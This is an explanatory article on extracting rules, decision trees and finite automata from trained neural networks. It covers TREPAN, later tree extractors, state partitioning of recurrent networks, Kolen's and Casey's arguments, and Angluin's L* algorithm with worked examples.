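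Most rules were much narrower. The first 10 covered 30.2% of the positions, the first 100 covered 47.8%, and the first 1,000 covered 61.6%. Even 10,000 rules left 15.6% uncovered. Each rule describes a box, and no finite number of boxes can exactly fill a region with a curved boundary. Thrun questioned whether accurate and compact rules would ever be possible for arbitrary networks, which "are their own best description".

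Both interval methods read the network's weights, so neither is strictly pedagogical, even if surveys classify them that way. Saito and Nakano's unreliable test needs only the network's outputs.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik's 1994 algorithm treated extraction as a learning task, but it still used queries about whole regions, such as whether every input that satisfies certain conditions belongs to a class. Answering such a query means testing a rule, and the available tests often confirmed only rules that were too specific. Craven therefore switched to membership queries, which take little compute and work on almost any model. Craven also replaced rules with a decision tree, which assigns a class to every input from the start, so it never has to search for uncovered regions as Thrun's learner did.

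Craven and Shavlik published the result, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), and Craven's thesis describes a fuller version. (The name stands for "trees parroting networks".) The algorithm addresses a weakness of ordinary tree learners, which run short of data. Each test divides the training examples, so tests near the bottom of a tree may depend on only a few of them. TREPAN can make up more inputs and have the network label them. It works as follows:

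1. Run the training examples through the network and replace their labels with the network's answers.
2. Start with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
3. Choose the leaf where another test could increase fidelity the most.
4. Gather the training examples that reach this leaf, and add artificial inputs that would also reach it until there are enough.
5. Find the test that best separates the network's classes, and split the leaf.
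6. Repeat from step 3 until every leaf is finished or the tree reaches its size limit.

A small tree usually cannot match the network everywhere, so TREPAN concentrates on likely inputs when it generates artificial examples to query. It draws values for discrete features according to their frequency in the training data. For a continuous feature, it centres a bell curve on each training example's value, averages the curves, and draws from the result. It samples each feature independently, so it ignores correlations between features. The thesis version captures some of these correlations by re-estimating the distributions at a node from the examples that reach it, if those examples differ significantly from the ones higher in the tree.

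The artificial inputs must also satisfy the tests between the root and the node. An m-of-n test can be satisfied in several ways, so TREPAN picks conditions at random, in proportion to their probabilities, until enough of them hold. In Craven's example, x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x2 is true half the time. The path requires x1 > 0.4 and at least one of {x1 < 0.6, x2}. Once x1 exceeds 0.4, the two conditions have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, so TREPAN enforces "x1 < 0.6" with probability 2/5 and "x2" with probability 3/5. This only approximates the features' joint distribution under the constraints, although Craven thought it reproduced that distribution. Both conditions hold for 40% of the inputs drawn this way, compared with 25% under the true distribution.

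**Order of growth.** TREPAN expands the node with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the tree's fidelity on those inputs. A leaf that receives 40% of the inputs and has a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and has a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

To choose a test, TREPAN first finds the best single-feature test. The thesis version measures this by information gain, the reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about the network's answer. TREPAN then tries to turn the test into an m-of-n test by adding one condition at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It does not let a feature appear in two m-of-n tests on the same path, because finding an input that satisfies both could be a hard search problem.

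**Stopping.** A node becomes a permanent leaf if the network almost certainly gives the same answer for every input that reaches it. The thesis derives how many unanimous answers this takes:

m = z²·(1 − ε)/ε

Here ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate, and z depends on the required confidence. With ε at 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 52 inputs. The other stopping rule limits the number of internal nodes, the ones that contain tests. The thesis version can also compare successive trees on held-out data and return the most faithful one.

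The five-input unit is a small example. Suppose all 32 inputs are equally likely. The unit is on for 8 of them, so its output has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. A test on x1 removes 0.31 bits, and no other feature removes more than about 0.06. Extending the test to "x1 and x2" would remove only 0.30 bits, so a search that accepts only improvements keeps x1 alone. If x1 is false, the unit is always off, so that branch needs no more tests.

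If x1 is true, the unit is on for 8 of the 16 inputs, so one bit of uncertainty remains. From here on, every artificial input has x1 set to true. The search starts with x2, which gains 0.19 bits. Adding x3 and raising m to 2 gives "x2 and x3", which gains 0.31 bits. Adding "not x5" and leaving m at 2 gives "at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}", which gains the whole bit. The finished tree has two tests, compared with six for a tree restricted to single features.

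The 1996 paper scored tests by gain ratio, which divides the gain by the uncertainty of the split and so gives more credit to uneven splits. With this score, the same search puts "at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5}" at the root and x1 below it. Like the earlier tree, this one has two tests and matches the network on all 32 inputs. A perfectly faithful tree is therefore only one of several possible descriptions of the network.

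### Results on classification problems

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The datasets ranged from 303 patients to 20,000 DNA sequences. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each test, and its trees could have no more than 15 internal nodes. For comparison, Craven and Shavlik trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3, a program that learns trees with m-of-n tests directly from the data.

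| | Heart | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| TREPAN internal nodes | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| C4.5 internal nodes | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |

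TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both other programs' trees on all four problems, and the differences were statistically significant except on promoters. ID2-of-3 uses the same kind of test as TREPAN, so TREPAN's advantage over it probably comes mainly from the network's labels and the extra inputs. Fidelity was lowest on promoters. Craven later explained that the promoter networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 features, which a small tree cannot express well.

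The thesis repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with at least 10,000 inputs per node and up to 31 internal nodes. Craven added the five-class stress-prediction part of NETtalk and a problem about diagnosing telephone-line faults. For the telephone problem, TREPAN described groups of twenty networks that voted together and had about 10,800 weights and biases in all. Fidelity was 96.8% on voting, 96.0% on heart disease, 94.1% on protein coding, 91.0% on NETtalk, 89.3% on telephone faults and 89.1% on promoters.

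Craven also improved ID2-of-3 for these tests and called the new version ID2-of-3+. TREPAN was more accurate than both C4.5 and ID2-of-3+ on five of the six problems, significantly so on three. On NETtalk, ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate than TREPAN (85.3% against 83.9%). Craven attributed this mainly to the size limit, and fidelity on NETtalk did keep rising as the trees grew. TREPAN's trees for this problem averaged 26 internal nodes, compared with 137 for ID2-of-3+.

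Counts of internal nodes make TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are. One of its trees for protein coding has only two tests, but the first requires at least 11 of 13 conditions to hold and the second at least 14 of 28. Each condition is the presence or absence of a particular three-letter DNA word. Some make biological sense, such as the absence of the three words that mark the end of a protein, but few readers could work out what 14 of 28 conditions mean together. For the promoter problem, the TREPAN trees in Craven's thesis referred to features 105.5 times on average, compared with 7 times for C4.5's trees. It is hard to accept, for this problem, Craven's claim that TREPAN's trees were generally as comprehensible as those from ordinary tree learners.

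(Craven also applied TREPAN to networks that controlled lifts and predicted exchange rates.)

### Which parts of TREPAN mattered

Craven then removed or changed one part of the algorithm at a time and measured fidelity on the same six problems.

On most problems, trees without m-of-n tests were less faithful than trees that used them and had the same number of internal nodes. The difference was largest on the promoters problem, where a single m-of-n test achieved higher fidelity than much larger trees with single-feature tests. Craven pointed out that this comparison does not control for the length of the tests.

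Growing the tree one level at a time instead of best-first made almost no difference to fidelity. Best-first growth mainly gives the user finer control over the tree's size. Re-estimating the distributions at each node had no visible effect either.

The source of the artificial inputs mattered much more. When TREPAN drew them evenly from the whole input space, fidelity fell on the heart disease, NETtalk and telephone fault problems. It fell sharply on telephone faults because TREPAN used its tests on regions where real cases rarely occur.

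Craven also ran TREPAN without artificial inputs, using only the relabelled training examples. Fidelity was clearly lower on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters. It was about the same on voting and on protein coding, where Craven thought the very large training sets made extra inputs less useful. On telephone faults, however, fidelity rose from 89.3% to more than 95%. Many features in this problem depend on one another, but TREPAN draws them independently, so its artificial inputs had misrepresented the real data.

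### What later methods changed

Many later methods still queried the network but built a different kind of tree. In *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, Dancey (2008) replaced the m-of-n tests with ordinary single-feature tests, which are easier to read. Dancey compared this method, ExTree, with C4.5 on twelve datasets. ExTree's trees were more accurate on eleven and more faithful to the networks on eleven, but they were usually larger. On a housing dataset, they averaged 93 nodes (counting leaves), compared with 38 for C4.5.

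Dancey also measured the effects of relabelling and artificial inputs separately, and found that relabelling produced most of the gain in fidelity. On a diabetes dataset, an ordinary C4.5 tree agreed with the network on 83.9% of cases. Training the tree on the network's labels raised this to 91.9%, and adding as many artificial inputs as there were original examples raised it only to 92.4%. Relabelling also made several trees smaller, which Dancey attributed to the network smoothing out noise in the data. Artificial inputs helped most on a noise-free dataset about balancing scales, where fidelity rose from 77.4% to 88.1% as Dancey added more of them. On a few datasets they reduced fidelity slightly, for much the same reason as in Craven's telephone problem.

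Dancey's second method, ExLMT, puts a logistic regression model in each leaf, so the tree no longer has to approximate slanted boundaries with many single-feature tests. Fidelity on the diabetes data rose to 98.3%, and the average tree shrank from 55 nodes to 4. However, readers have to interpret an equation at each leaf.

Other researchers changed how the tests are chosen. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes ANN-DT, which resembles the standard tree learner CART but trains on artificial examples labelled by the network, and DecText, which introduced a new criterion for splitting nodes. (The survey describes TREPAN as limited to two classes, but Craven's NETtalk experiments had five.) *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) includes a method that evolves trees by genetic programming to mimic a group of networks. *Concept Tree*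 (2019) kept TREPAN's m-of-n tests and related the variables to higher-level concepts to make the tests more readable.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) draws its queries from a model of the training data, a mixture of multidimensional bell curves. Features are independent within each curve, but the mixture can represent correlations between them. The method can also sample directly from the region of inputs that reach a given tree node. An older approach, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole space and discards those that do not reach the node, which leaves very few for the deeper nodes.

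Bastani and colleagues compared their method with CART on twelve combinations of problem and model, including five with neural networks, and it was more faithful every time. Some differences were small. For a network that classified skin diseases, the fidelity score was 0.997 against 0.964, and for one that classified breast tumours it was 0.956 against 0.949. (The score was F1, which combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms.)

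Bastani and colleagues also proved that with enough samples the extracted tree approaches the one that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. This makes the result more reproducible but does not guarantee that the tree is faithful to the network, because the greedy tree may itself be a poor description. When they extracted ten trees from a model of diabetes risk, with 20,000 samples at each step, 67% of the corresponding nodes in any two trees matched on average, compared with 25% for born-again trees.

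Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, addressed fidelity directly. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework from learning theory. In its simplest form, suppose the learner chooses from a finite set H of possible trees and finds one that agrees with the network on all m sampled inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fidelity of this tree is at least 1 − ε, provided that

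m ≥ (1/ε)·ln(|H|/δ)

If ε and δ are both 0.05, 337 inputs are enough for a million possible trees. The required number of inputs grows only with the logarithm of the number of trees, so even a very large set of trees is manageable.

A small tree rarely agrees with a network on every sampled input, so Ozaki and colleagues derived a version of the guarantee that allows up to k disagreements. They built it into a tree learner called TREPAC and tried it on BERT-type language models, where it revealed gender bias about occupations. The guarantee applies only to inputs from the distribution that the learner sampled, so it would not have helped with Craven's telephone problem. It also assumes that some tree in H matches the network exactly, which is unlikely for a network with continuous inputs and curved boundaries.

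A tree with high average fidelity can still be unreliable on some branches. *ReasonX* (2026), a system for reasoning about explanations, therefore attaches a separate fidelity estimate to each leaf, so a user can see how likely the original model is to agree with the rule that applies to a given case.

Researchers can also change the network instead of the extractor, much as Blasig did for decompositional methods. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) penalises a network during training if small trees cannot imitate it well in each region of the input space. The resulting trees had an average fidelity of 89%. A stronger penalty raised fidelity to nearly 100% but made the network less accurate.

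Researchers still often compare new methods with TREPAN, though not always in its original form. *NN2Rules* (2022) compares its decompositional method with a simplified TREPAN that learns only from relabelled training examples. Craven's own tests suggest that this version does well when data are plentiful but can be considerably less faithful to the network when they are scarce, so a method that beats it may not beat the original.

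Nearly all these methods still grow their trees greedily, one test at a time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that solvers can now find optimal trees, and that researchers could use them for extraction by replacing the true labels with the network's outputs. The resulting trees would have the best possible trade-off between fidelity and size on the labelled inputs, but the choice of inputs would matter as much as before.

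Queries can recover a model exactly if the model has the same form as the description being extracted. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs decision trees and random forests (groups of trees that vote) with perfect fidelity and certifies that the copy is equivalent. L*, an algorithm for learning automata from queries, offers a similar guarantee when the target is a finite automaton.

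## How are automata read from the hidden states of recurrent networks?

The rules and trees described so far apply to inputs with a fixed set of features, but a recurrent network can read a string of any length. It computes each hidden state from the previous one and the current symbol, and a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) updates its state in the same way. A DFA is therefore a natural way to describe a network that has learned to accept some strings and reject others.

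The resemblance is closest in second-order networks, which update each hidden unit by

Si(t+1) = g(Σj,k Wijk · Sj(t) · Ik(t))

Here Sj is the activation of hidden unit j, Ik is that of input unit k, and g is the logistic function. Only the input unit for the current symbol is on, so the network uses a separate table of weights for each symbol, much as a DFA has a separate column of transitions for each symbol.

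A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, while a hidden state can be any point in a continuous space. Extracting a DFA therefore requires deciding which points count as the same state, and most of the difficulties come from this decision.

### Dividing the state space into cells

Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called their procedure dynamic state partitioning. It can run during training or afterwards:

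1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With H hidden units, this gives q^H cells.
2. Start from the network's initial hidden state. The cell that contains it becomes the automaton's start state.
3. From that hidden state, feed the network each possible symbol and record which cell the new hidden state falls into. If the cell is new, it becomes a new state. Either way, draw a transition to it.
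4. Repeat step 3 for every new state until there are none left.
5. Mark the states in which the network accepts.
6. Minimise the automaton with a standard algorithm, which merges states that no further input could tell apart.
7. Repeat with other values of q and other networks, and choose among the results.

Suppose a network with two hidden units has learned to accept strings with an even number of 1s, and that it accepts when its first unit is above 0.5. With q = 2, each unit is either low or high, so there are four cells. The search might go like this:

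| Cell | First hidden state found there | After a 0 | After a 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (high, low) | (0.9, 0.2), the start | (0.8, 0.7), in C | (0.1, 0.3), in B | Yes |
| B (low, low) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.4), in B | (0.8, 0.1), in A | No |
| C (high, high) | (0.8, 0.7) | (0.9, 0.8), in C | (0.2, 0.1), in B | Yes |

The search never reaches the fourth cell, so that cell gets no state. A and C both accept, and both go to C on a 0 and to B on a 1, so minimisation merges them. This leaves the two-state automaton for this language.

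The method is workable because it visits only the cells that the network reaches. Six units with four intervals each already give 4,096 cells. But if the hidden states scatter widely, the search may still have to visit a great many. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) point out in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* that Omlin and Giles demonstrated equal intervals in 1996 on networks with 8 hidden values, whereas newer networks can have thousands. With 100 units, even two intervals per unit (q = 2) give about 10^30 cells.

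The transitions from a cell also depend on which hidden state reaches it first. Another hidden state in the same cell might lead to a different cell, so the order of the search can change the automaton.

One network can therefore give many automata. Giles and colleagues extracted automata with different values of q from networks with different sizes and starting weights, and looked for one that kept appearing and had few states. Omlin and Giles used a heuristic to choose among automata that all fitted the training strings.

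Giles and colleagues tried this on a grammar they did not know. A program generated a random ten-state DFA, and they trained four second-order networks on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. Three of the networks, two with 10 hidden units and one with 6, learned the strings. One of the larger networks gave a ten-state automaton with q = 2, and the smaller one gave the same automaton with q = 2, 3 and 4. Other settings gave automata that were all different and usually had more than 100 states. Giles and colleagues correctly guessed that the ten-state automaton was the hidden grammar.

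The networks made errors on some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1%, while the automaton is correct on strings of any length. This makes the automaton a success for someone who wants the grammar, but an inaccurate description of a network on exactly the strings that the network gets wrong.

### Four common ingredients

Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, demonstrated another extraction method at about the same time, and many more followed. Jacobsson (2005) reviewed these methods in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* and found that nearly all of them divide the state space, generate hidden states by feeding the network inputs, build rules from the observed transitions, and minimise the result.

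The methods differ mainly in the first two steps. Many later methods replaced equal intervals with clustering, which groups the hidden states that actually occur. The number of groups then doesn't automatically grow with the number of hidden units, but someone usually has to choose it.

A method can generate the hidden states by searching systematically, as in the procedure above, or by running a sample of strings through the network and recording the states and transitions that occur. A search tries every symbol from every state, so it misses no transitions, but it takes a lot of computation when the alphabet is large. Sampling takes less, but a transition may never occur in the sample, or the same symbol may appear to lead from one state to several others. Some methods resolve such conflicts by keeping only the most frequent transition. Others, which Jacobsson's doctoral thesis (2006) treats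 separately, extract a stochastic machine that gives each transition a probability.

### Tests on the Tomita languages

Most experiments use seven languages that Tomita proposed in 1982, whose strings consist of 0s and 1s. Their correct automata are known, so researchers can check whether an extracted automaton is exactly right. The last column of the table gives a measure of difficulty from *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). It is the average number of symbols that must change in a string of length 14 to switch it between accepted and rejected.

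| | Accepted strings | States in the smallest DFA | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 | 4.00 |
| 2 | Repetitions of 10 | 3 | 4.00 |
| 3 | An odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 | 1.30 |
| 4 | No 000 anywhere | 4 | 1.22 |
| 5 | Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | 1.00 |
| 6 | Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 7 | A run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be empty) | 5 | 1.75 |

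In languages 5 and 6, one change is always enough, so a network cannot afford to ignore any symbol.

Giles and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units on language 4 and extracted automata from it as it learned, using several values of q. The number of states rose at first and then fell. Once the network had learned the language, the minimised automaton had four states for each value of q. Such agreement suggests that the states reflect the network's computation and not just the choice of cells.

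Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested how much the number of clusters matters. They used k-means, which sorts points into K groups around K centres, and kept the most frequent transition for each group and symbol. For each language they trained ten second-order networks from different random initial hidden states, and extracted an automaton from each network with every K from 3 to 15. Of the 130 automata per language, all were correct for language 1 and half for language 3, and the average over the seven languages was 75%.

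Most failures came from small values of K. If two states that respond differently to a 1 share a cluster, the network's transitions appear random, although the network is deterministic. A large K does much less harm, because minimisation removes the surplus states. The range of K tested also lowered the success rates. Because the training strings had at least three symbols, the extracted automata needed extra states to represent this minimum length. For language 3 they had six states instead of five, so extraction was bound to fail for K = 3, 4 and 5, which account for 23% of the attempts.

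Wang and colleagues could sometimes extract the correct automaton before training had finished. This worked for language 3, but for language 5 extraction succeeded only once the network had stopped making mistakes on the test strings. After ten passes through the training data for language 3, one network classified 99% of short test strings correctly but only about 9% of strings with 200 symbols. The automaton extracted at that point classified all the long strings correctly, so its fidelity to the network on those strings was also only about 9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that extraction could improve performance on long sequences, which seems reasonable, but this automaton would usually mispredict the network's output on them.

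### Results for other kinds of network

The comparative study extended these tests to four other kinds of network. Elman networks add weighted contributions from the input and the hidden state. MI-RNNs also multiply the two contributions, which approximates the second-order design. LSTMs and GRUs, the two kinds most widely used in practice, have gates that control how much of the old state to keep. Wang and colleagues gave all five kinds roughly the same number of weights, trained each to 100% accuracy on its training strings, and again extracted 130 automata for each network type and language.

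Every kind of network gave at least some correct automata for the easier languages, but only second-order networks and MI-RNNs did for languages 5 and 6. On language 2, automata from Elman networks were close to 100% accurate on average, yet only about 10% of them were exactly right.

The failures of LSTMs and GRUs are surprising, since both learned their training sets faster than the other networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of these two networks may not form groups that k-means can separate by distance, though the gates may still be able to distinguish them. If so, the clustering fails to find states that the network does represent. The experiment does not settle this, because a network can classify every training string correctly without having learned the language.

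Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, measured fidelity directly. They gave four training strings the wrong label, so that the networks would no longer be perfect, and used K = 20 clusters. For languages 3, 4 and 7, fidelity was at least 0.89 for every network except the MI-RNN, which scored 0.98, 0.69 and 0.40. The MI-RNNs were still at least 99% accurate. The fidelity of the automata extracted from them rose as K increased towards 30, so having too few clusters was again part of the problem. These figures come from a single trial per case and are surprising given the MI-RNN's good results in the comparative study.

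The same paper shows that short strings can be a weak test. On language 3, the automaton from the Elman network matched it on every test string. In a separate test without wrong labels, Wang and colleagues took 200-symbol strings that an Elman network had correctly accepted and made single changes that should have left them acceptable. The network accepted every altered version of only 4% of the strings.

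### Kolen's objection

Wang and colleagues presented their 2017 experiments partly as a reply to Kolen (1994), who argued in *Fool's Gold* that extraction can produce finite-state descriptions of systems that are not finite-state. In automata theory, two states are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction methods instead group hidden states that are close together, and these can still lead to different outputs.

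One of Kolen's examples uses a single number x, which changes at each step to 4x(1 − x). The output is A if x is below 0.5 and B if it is above. The starting values 0.300 and 0.301 might fall in the same cell, and they give the same outputs for the first seven steps. At the eighth step, however, the values are about 0.448 and 0.719, so the outputs are A and B. Using smaller cells delays this split but does not prevent it.

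Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three hidden units. A thousand hidden states began within a ball of radius 0.01, and all gave the output A. One step later they all gave B. By step seven the outputs had begun to differ, and by step 50 the points had spread across the whole region in which the network operates. If an extraction method treated the original ball as one state, no single sequence of outputs would follow from that state. The network receives no input and recognises no language, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not that it affects trained recognisers.

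Kolen also argued that the kind of automaton depends on the observer. An observer might record at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. The record contains runs of "r" and "l" of nearly equal length. For a collection of wheels with different speeds, these sequences form a context-free language, which no DFA can recognise because it would have to count runs of any length. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive, a more complex class. Kolen concluded that it is the researcher's bias that makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton.

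This part of the argument has less force for a network trained to accept or reject strings, because its output unit determines which strings it accepts, however an observer interprets its hidden states. If a DFA accepts exactly that set of strings, there is only one smallest such DFA. So if different choices of cells lead to different minimal DFAs, at most one of them is correct.

A network may learn a language that no DFA can recognize. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe recurrent networks that learned to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages. An extracted DFA could match such a network only up to some string length, and would need more states to match it on longer strings.

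### Casey's result

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked what must be true of a network that carries out a finite-state computation. The key condition is robustness, meaning that the network must keep giving the right answers even if a little noise disturbs its hidden state at every step.

Casey proved that if a recurrent network behaves like a finite automaton despite noise, its hidden states must fall into separate regions that correspond to the automaton's states. Two hidden states that require different answers to some future string cannot lie so close that noise could turn one into the other. Each region must also have some width, because noise spreads the hidden states around. Tino, Horne and colleagues explain in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that a region must attract nearby hidden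 states if some string takes the automaton from the corresponding state back to itself. The network can read that string repeatedly, with fresh noise each time, and must end each reading in the same region.

A single logistic unit behaves like this if it has a weight of 10 from its own previous activation and a bias of −5. If it starts at 0.6, its next three activations are about 0.73, 0.91 and 0.98. If it starts at 0.8, they are about 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99. Three steps shrink the difference from 0.2 to less than 0.01. Activations that start above 0.5 approach 0.993 and those that start below it approach 0.007, so the unit reliably stores one bit.

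Under Casey's conditions, the partitioning method of Giles and colleagues recovers the right automaton if the cells are small enough. This is compatible with Kolen's result that finding a finite automaton does not prove that a network works like one, because Casey assumed that the network does so robustly and showed that the automaton's states can then be found in its hidden states. Neither result can be used to determine whether a particular trained network robustly works like a finite automaton, and no finite set of test strings can establish robustness for strings of every length.

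The experiments with second-order networks suggest that training on simple regular languages often produces well-separated regions. However, they only partly address Kolen's concern, which was what happens when the hidden state of one trained network changes slightly. Wang and colleagues instead varied the initial hidden state before training and trained a new network from each one. Their success rates show that k-means can usually handle the networks that different training runs produce, but not that small differences in hidden state fade away within each network.

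Kolen accepted that none of this matters to someone who uses a network only to find an automaton and then discards it, but algorithms that learn automata without a network already existed. Other researchers changed the networks themselves. Zeng and colleagues replaced the continuous hidden activations with a step function, and Das and Mozer built clustering into training. These networks are easier to translate into automata, but like Blasig's, they differ from the ordinary networks that needed explaining.

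Jacobsson's own method, CrySSMEx, begins with a crude stochastic machine and refines it step by step, splitting states where the machine predicts the network's behaviour poorly and merging states that behave alike. This treatment of states is much closer to the definition that Kolen insisted on. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a version of the method to a network trained to predict language. Jacobsson's thesis also reports tests on a very large network and a chaotic system, where the machine can only be an approximation.

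Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with a separate state for every prefix of the sample strings and merge those whose hidden states are similar. They extracted faithful automata for all seven Tomita languages. Extraction improved with more data and with continued training after the network had learned the task. The extra training compressed the hidden states into fewer distinct groups, so two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easy it is to extract automata from them.

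### Neither single units nor a black box

Most of these methods belong to the compositional class, which surveys added to the original taxonomy. They need less access to the network than decompositional methods because they do not use the weights. A researcher only has to record hidden states and, for a systematic search, restart the network from a recorded state. The same procedure therefore runs on almost any recurrent network, although the results for LSTMs show that it may not succeed.

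The resulting automaton also explains less about the network's parts. In the example with two hidden units, the second unit distinguishes cells A and C, but minimisation merges them. The final automaton describes what the network does with strings, but not what either unit contributes.

Hidden states suggest which strings the network treats alike. A pedagogical method doesn't use them, so it has to find this out by adding different endings to the strings and comparing the network's answers. Only one of the algorithms in Jacobsson's survey worked without looking at the hidden states.

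## How are automata learned by querying recurrent networks?

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a DFA by querying an oracle and needs no access to hidden states. For a membership query, the oracle says whether a string belongs to the language. For an equivalence query, it either confirms a proposed DFA or returns a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies wrongly. L* compares strings by adding the same endings to each and checking whether the results belong to the language. If some DFA recognises the language, L* finds the smallest one.

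### The observation table

L* records the answers in a table. The table has a row for each prefix in a set and for each extension of those prefixes by one symbol, and a column for each ending in a second set. An entry is 1 if the row's string followed by the column's ending is in the language, and 0 otherwise. Strings with different rows must lead to different states, because some ending completes one to a string in the language but not the other. L* treats strings with the same row as one state until it finds an ending that separates them.

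The table has to meet two conditions before L* can build a DFA from it. It is closed if every extended prefix has the same row as some prefix in the set, so that each transition leads to a known state. It is consistent if any two prefixes with the same row still have the same row after both are extended by the same symbol. Smofsky and Panangaden (2024), in *Learning Automata*, set out the procedure as follows:

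1. Start with the empty string as the only prefix and the only ending.
2. Fill in the table with membership queries. If it is not closed, add the extended prefix whose row is missing. If it is not consistent, add an ending that separates the two prefixes. Repeat until it is both.
3. Build a DFA with one state per distinct row, and propose it in an equivalence query.
4. If the oracle returns a counterexample, add it and all its prefixes to the set and go back to step 2.

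One example is the language of strings over {a, b} whose number of a's is divisible by three. The empty string is in the language, so its row is 1. Of its two extensions, "b" also has the row 1, but "a" has the row 0, which no prefix has yet. L* therefore adds "a" as a prefix. The new extensions "aa" and "ab" both have the row 0, so the table is now closed and gives a DFA with two states. This DFA accepts only strings without a's.

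The string "aaa" is a counterexample, so L* adds "aa" and "aaa" as prefixes. The table becomes inconsistent because "a" and "aa" have the same row, but appending "a" to each gives "aa", which is outside the language, and "aaa", which is in it. L* adds the ending "a" to separate the two prefixes.

| Prefixes and extensions | No ending | Ending "a" | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, aaa, b, aaab | 1 | 0 | A |
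| a, ab, aaaa | 0 | 0 | B |
| aa, aab | 0 | 1 | C |

The repaired table has three distinct rows. Reading a moves the new DFA from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and reading b leaves the state unchanged. This is the correct automaton, and the whole run takes 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

### Why the number of queries stays small

Suppose the smallest correct DFA has n states. Prefixes that lead to the same state have the same row for any choice of endings, so the table never has more than n distinct rows. Every counterexample leads to at least one new distinct row, so L* makes at most n equivalence queries. The survey *Model Learning* (2019) gives a bound of O(|Σ|·m·n²) membership queries, where |Σ| is the number of symbols and m is the length of the longest counterexample.

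The factor m arises because L* adds every prefix of a counterexample. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe a variant that adds only one. It replaces the beginning of the counterexample with the prefix that represents the state reached so far, and looks for the point where the oracle's answer changes. In "aaa", the first "a" is its own representative, so replacing it changes nothing. The two-state DFA treats "aa" like "a", so the variant next replaces "aa" with "a". This gives the string "aa", which is not in the language, so the answer changes. The remaining ending, "a", therefore separates "aa" from "a".

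A binary search finds this point in about log m queries, and the total is at most n·log m + n²·(1 + |Σ|) membership queries. For 100 states (n), two symbols (|Σ|) and counterexamples of length 1,000 (m), the bound is about 31,000 queries, compared with an original bound on the order of 20 million.

Both bounds depend on the learner receiving counterexamples. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) considers languages that contain a single binary string of length k. A DFA with k + 2 states recognises such a language, but a learner without counterexamples may need 2^k − 1 queries to find the string (more than a million for k = 20), because each query may rule out only one candidate.

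### The missing oracle

A trained network answers a membership query by classifying the string, but nobody can answer equivalence queries about it exactly. A program can compare two DFAs by running them in parallel and checking every pair of states they reach together, a search that ends because the number of pairs is finite. The same search may never end for a recurrent network, because the network can keep reaching new hidden states.

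In *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) implemented L* in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and proved properties of the running code. Even with an imperfect oracle, L* terminates if the language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, and the resulting DFA is no larger than the smallest correct one. That DFA is guaranteed to be correct only if the oracle also never confirms a wrong DFA.

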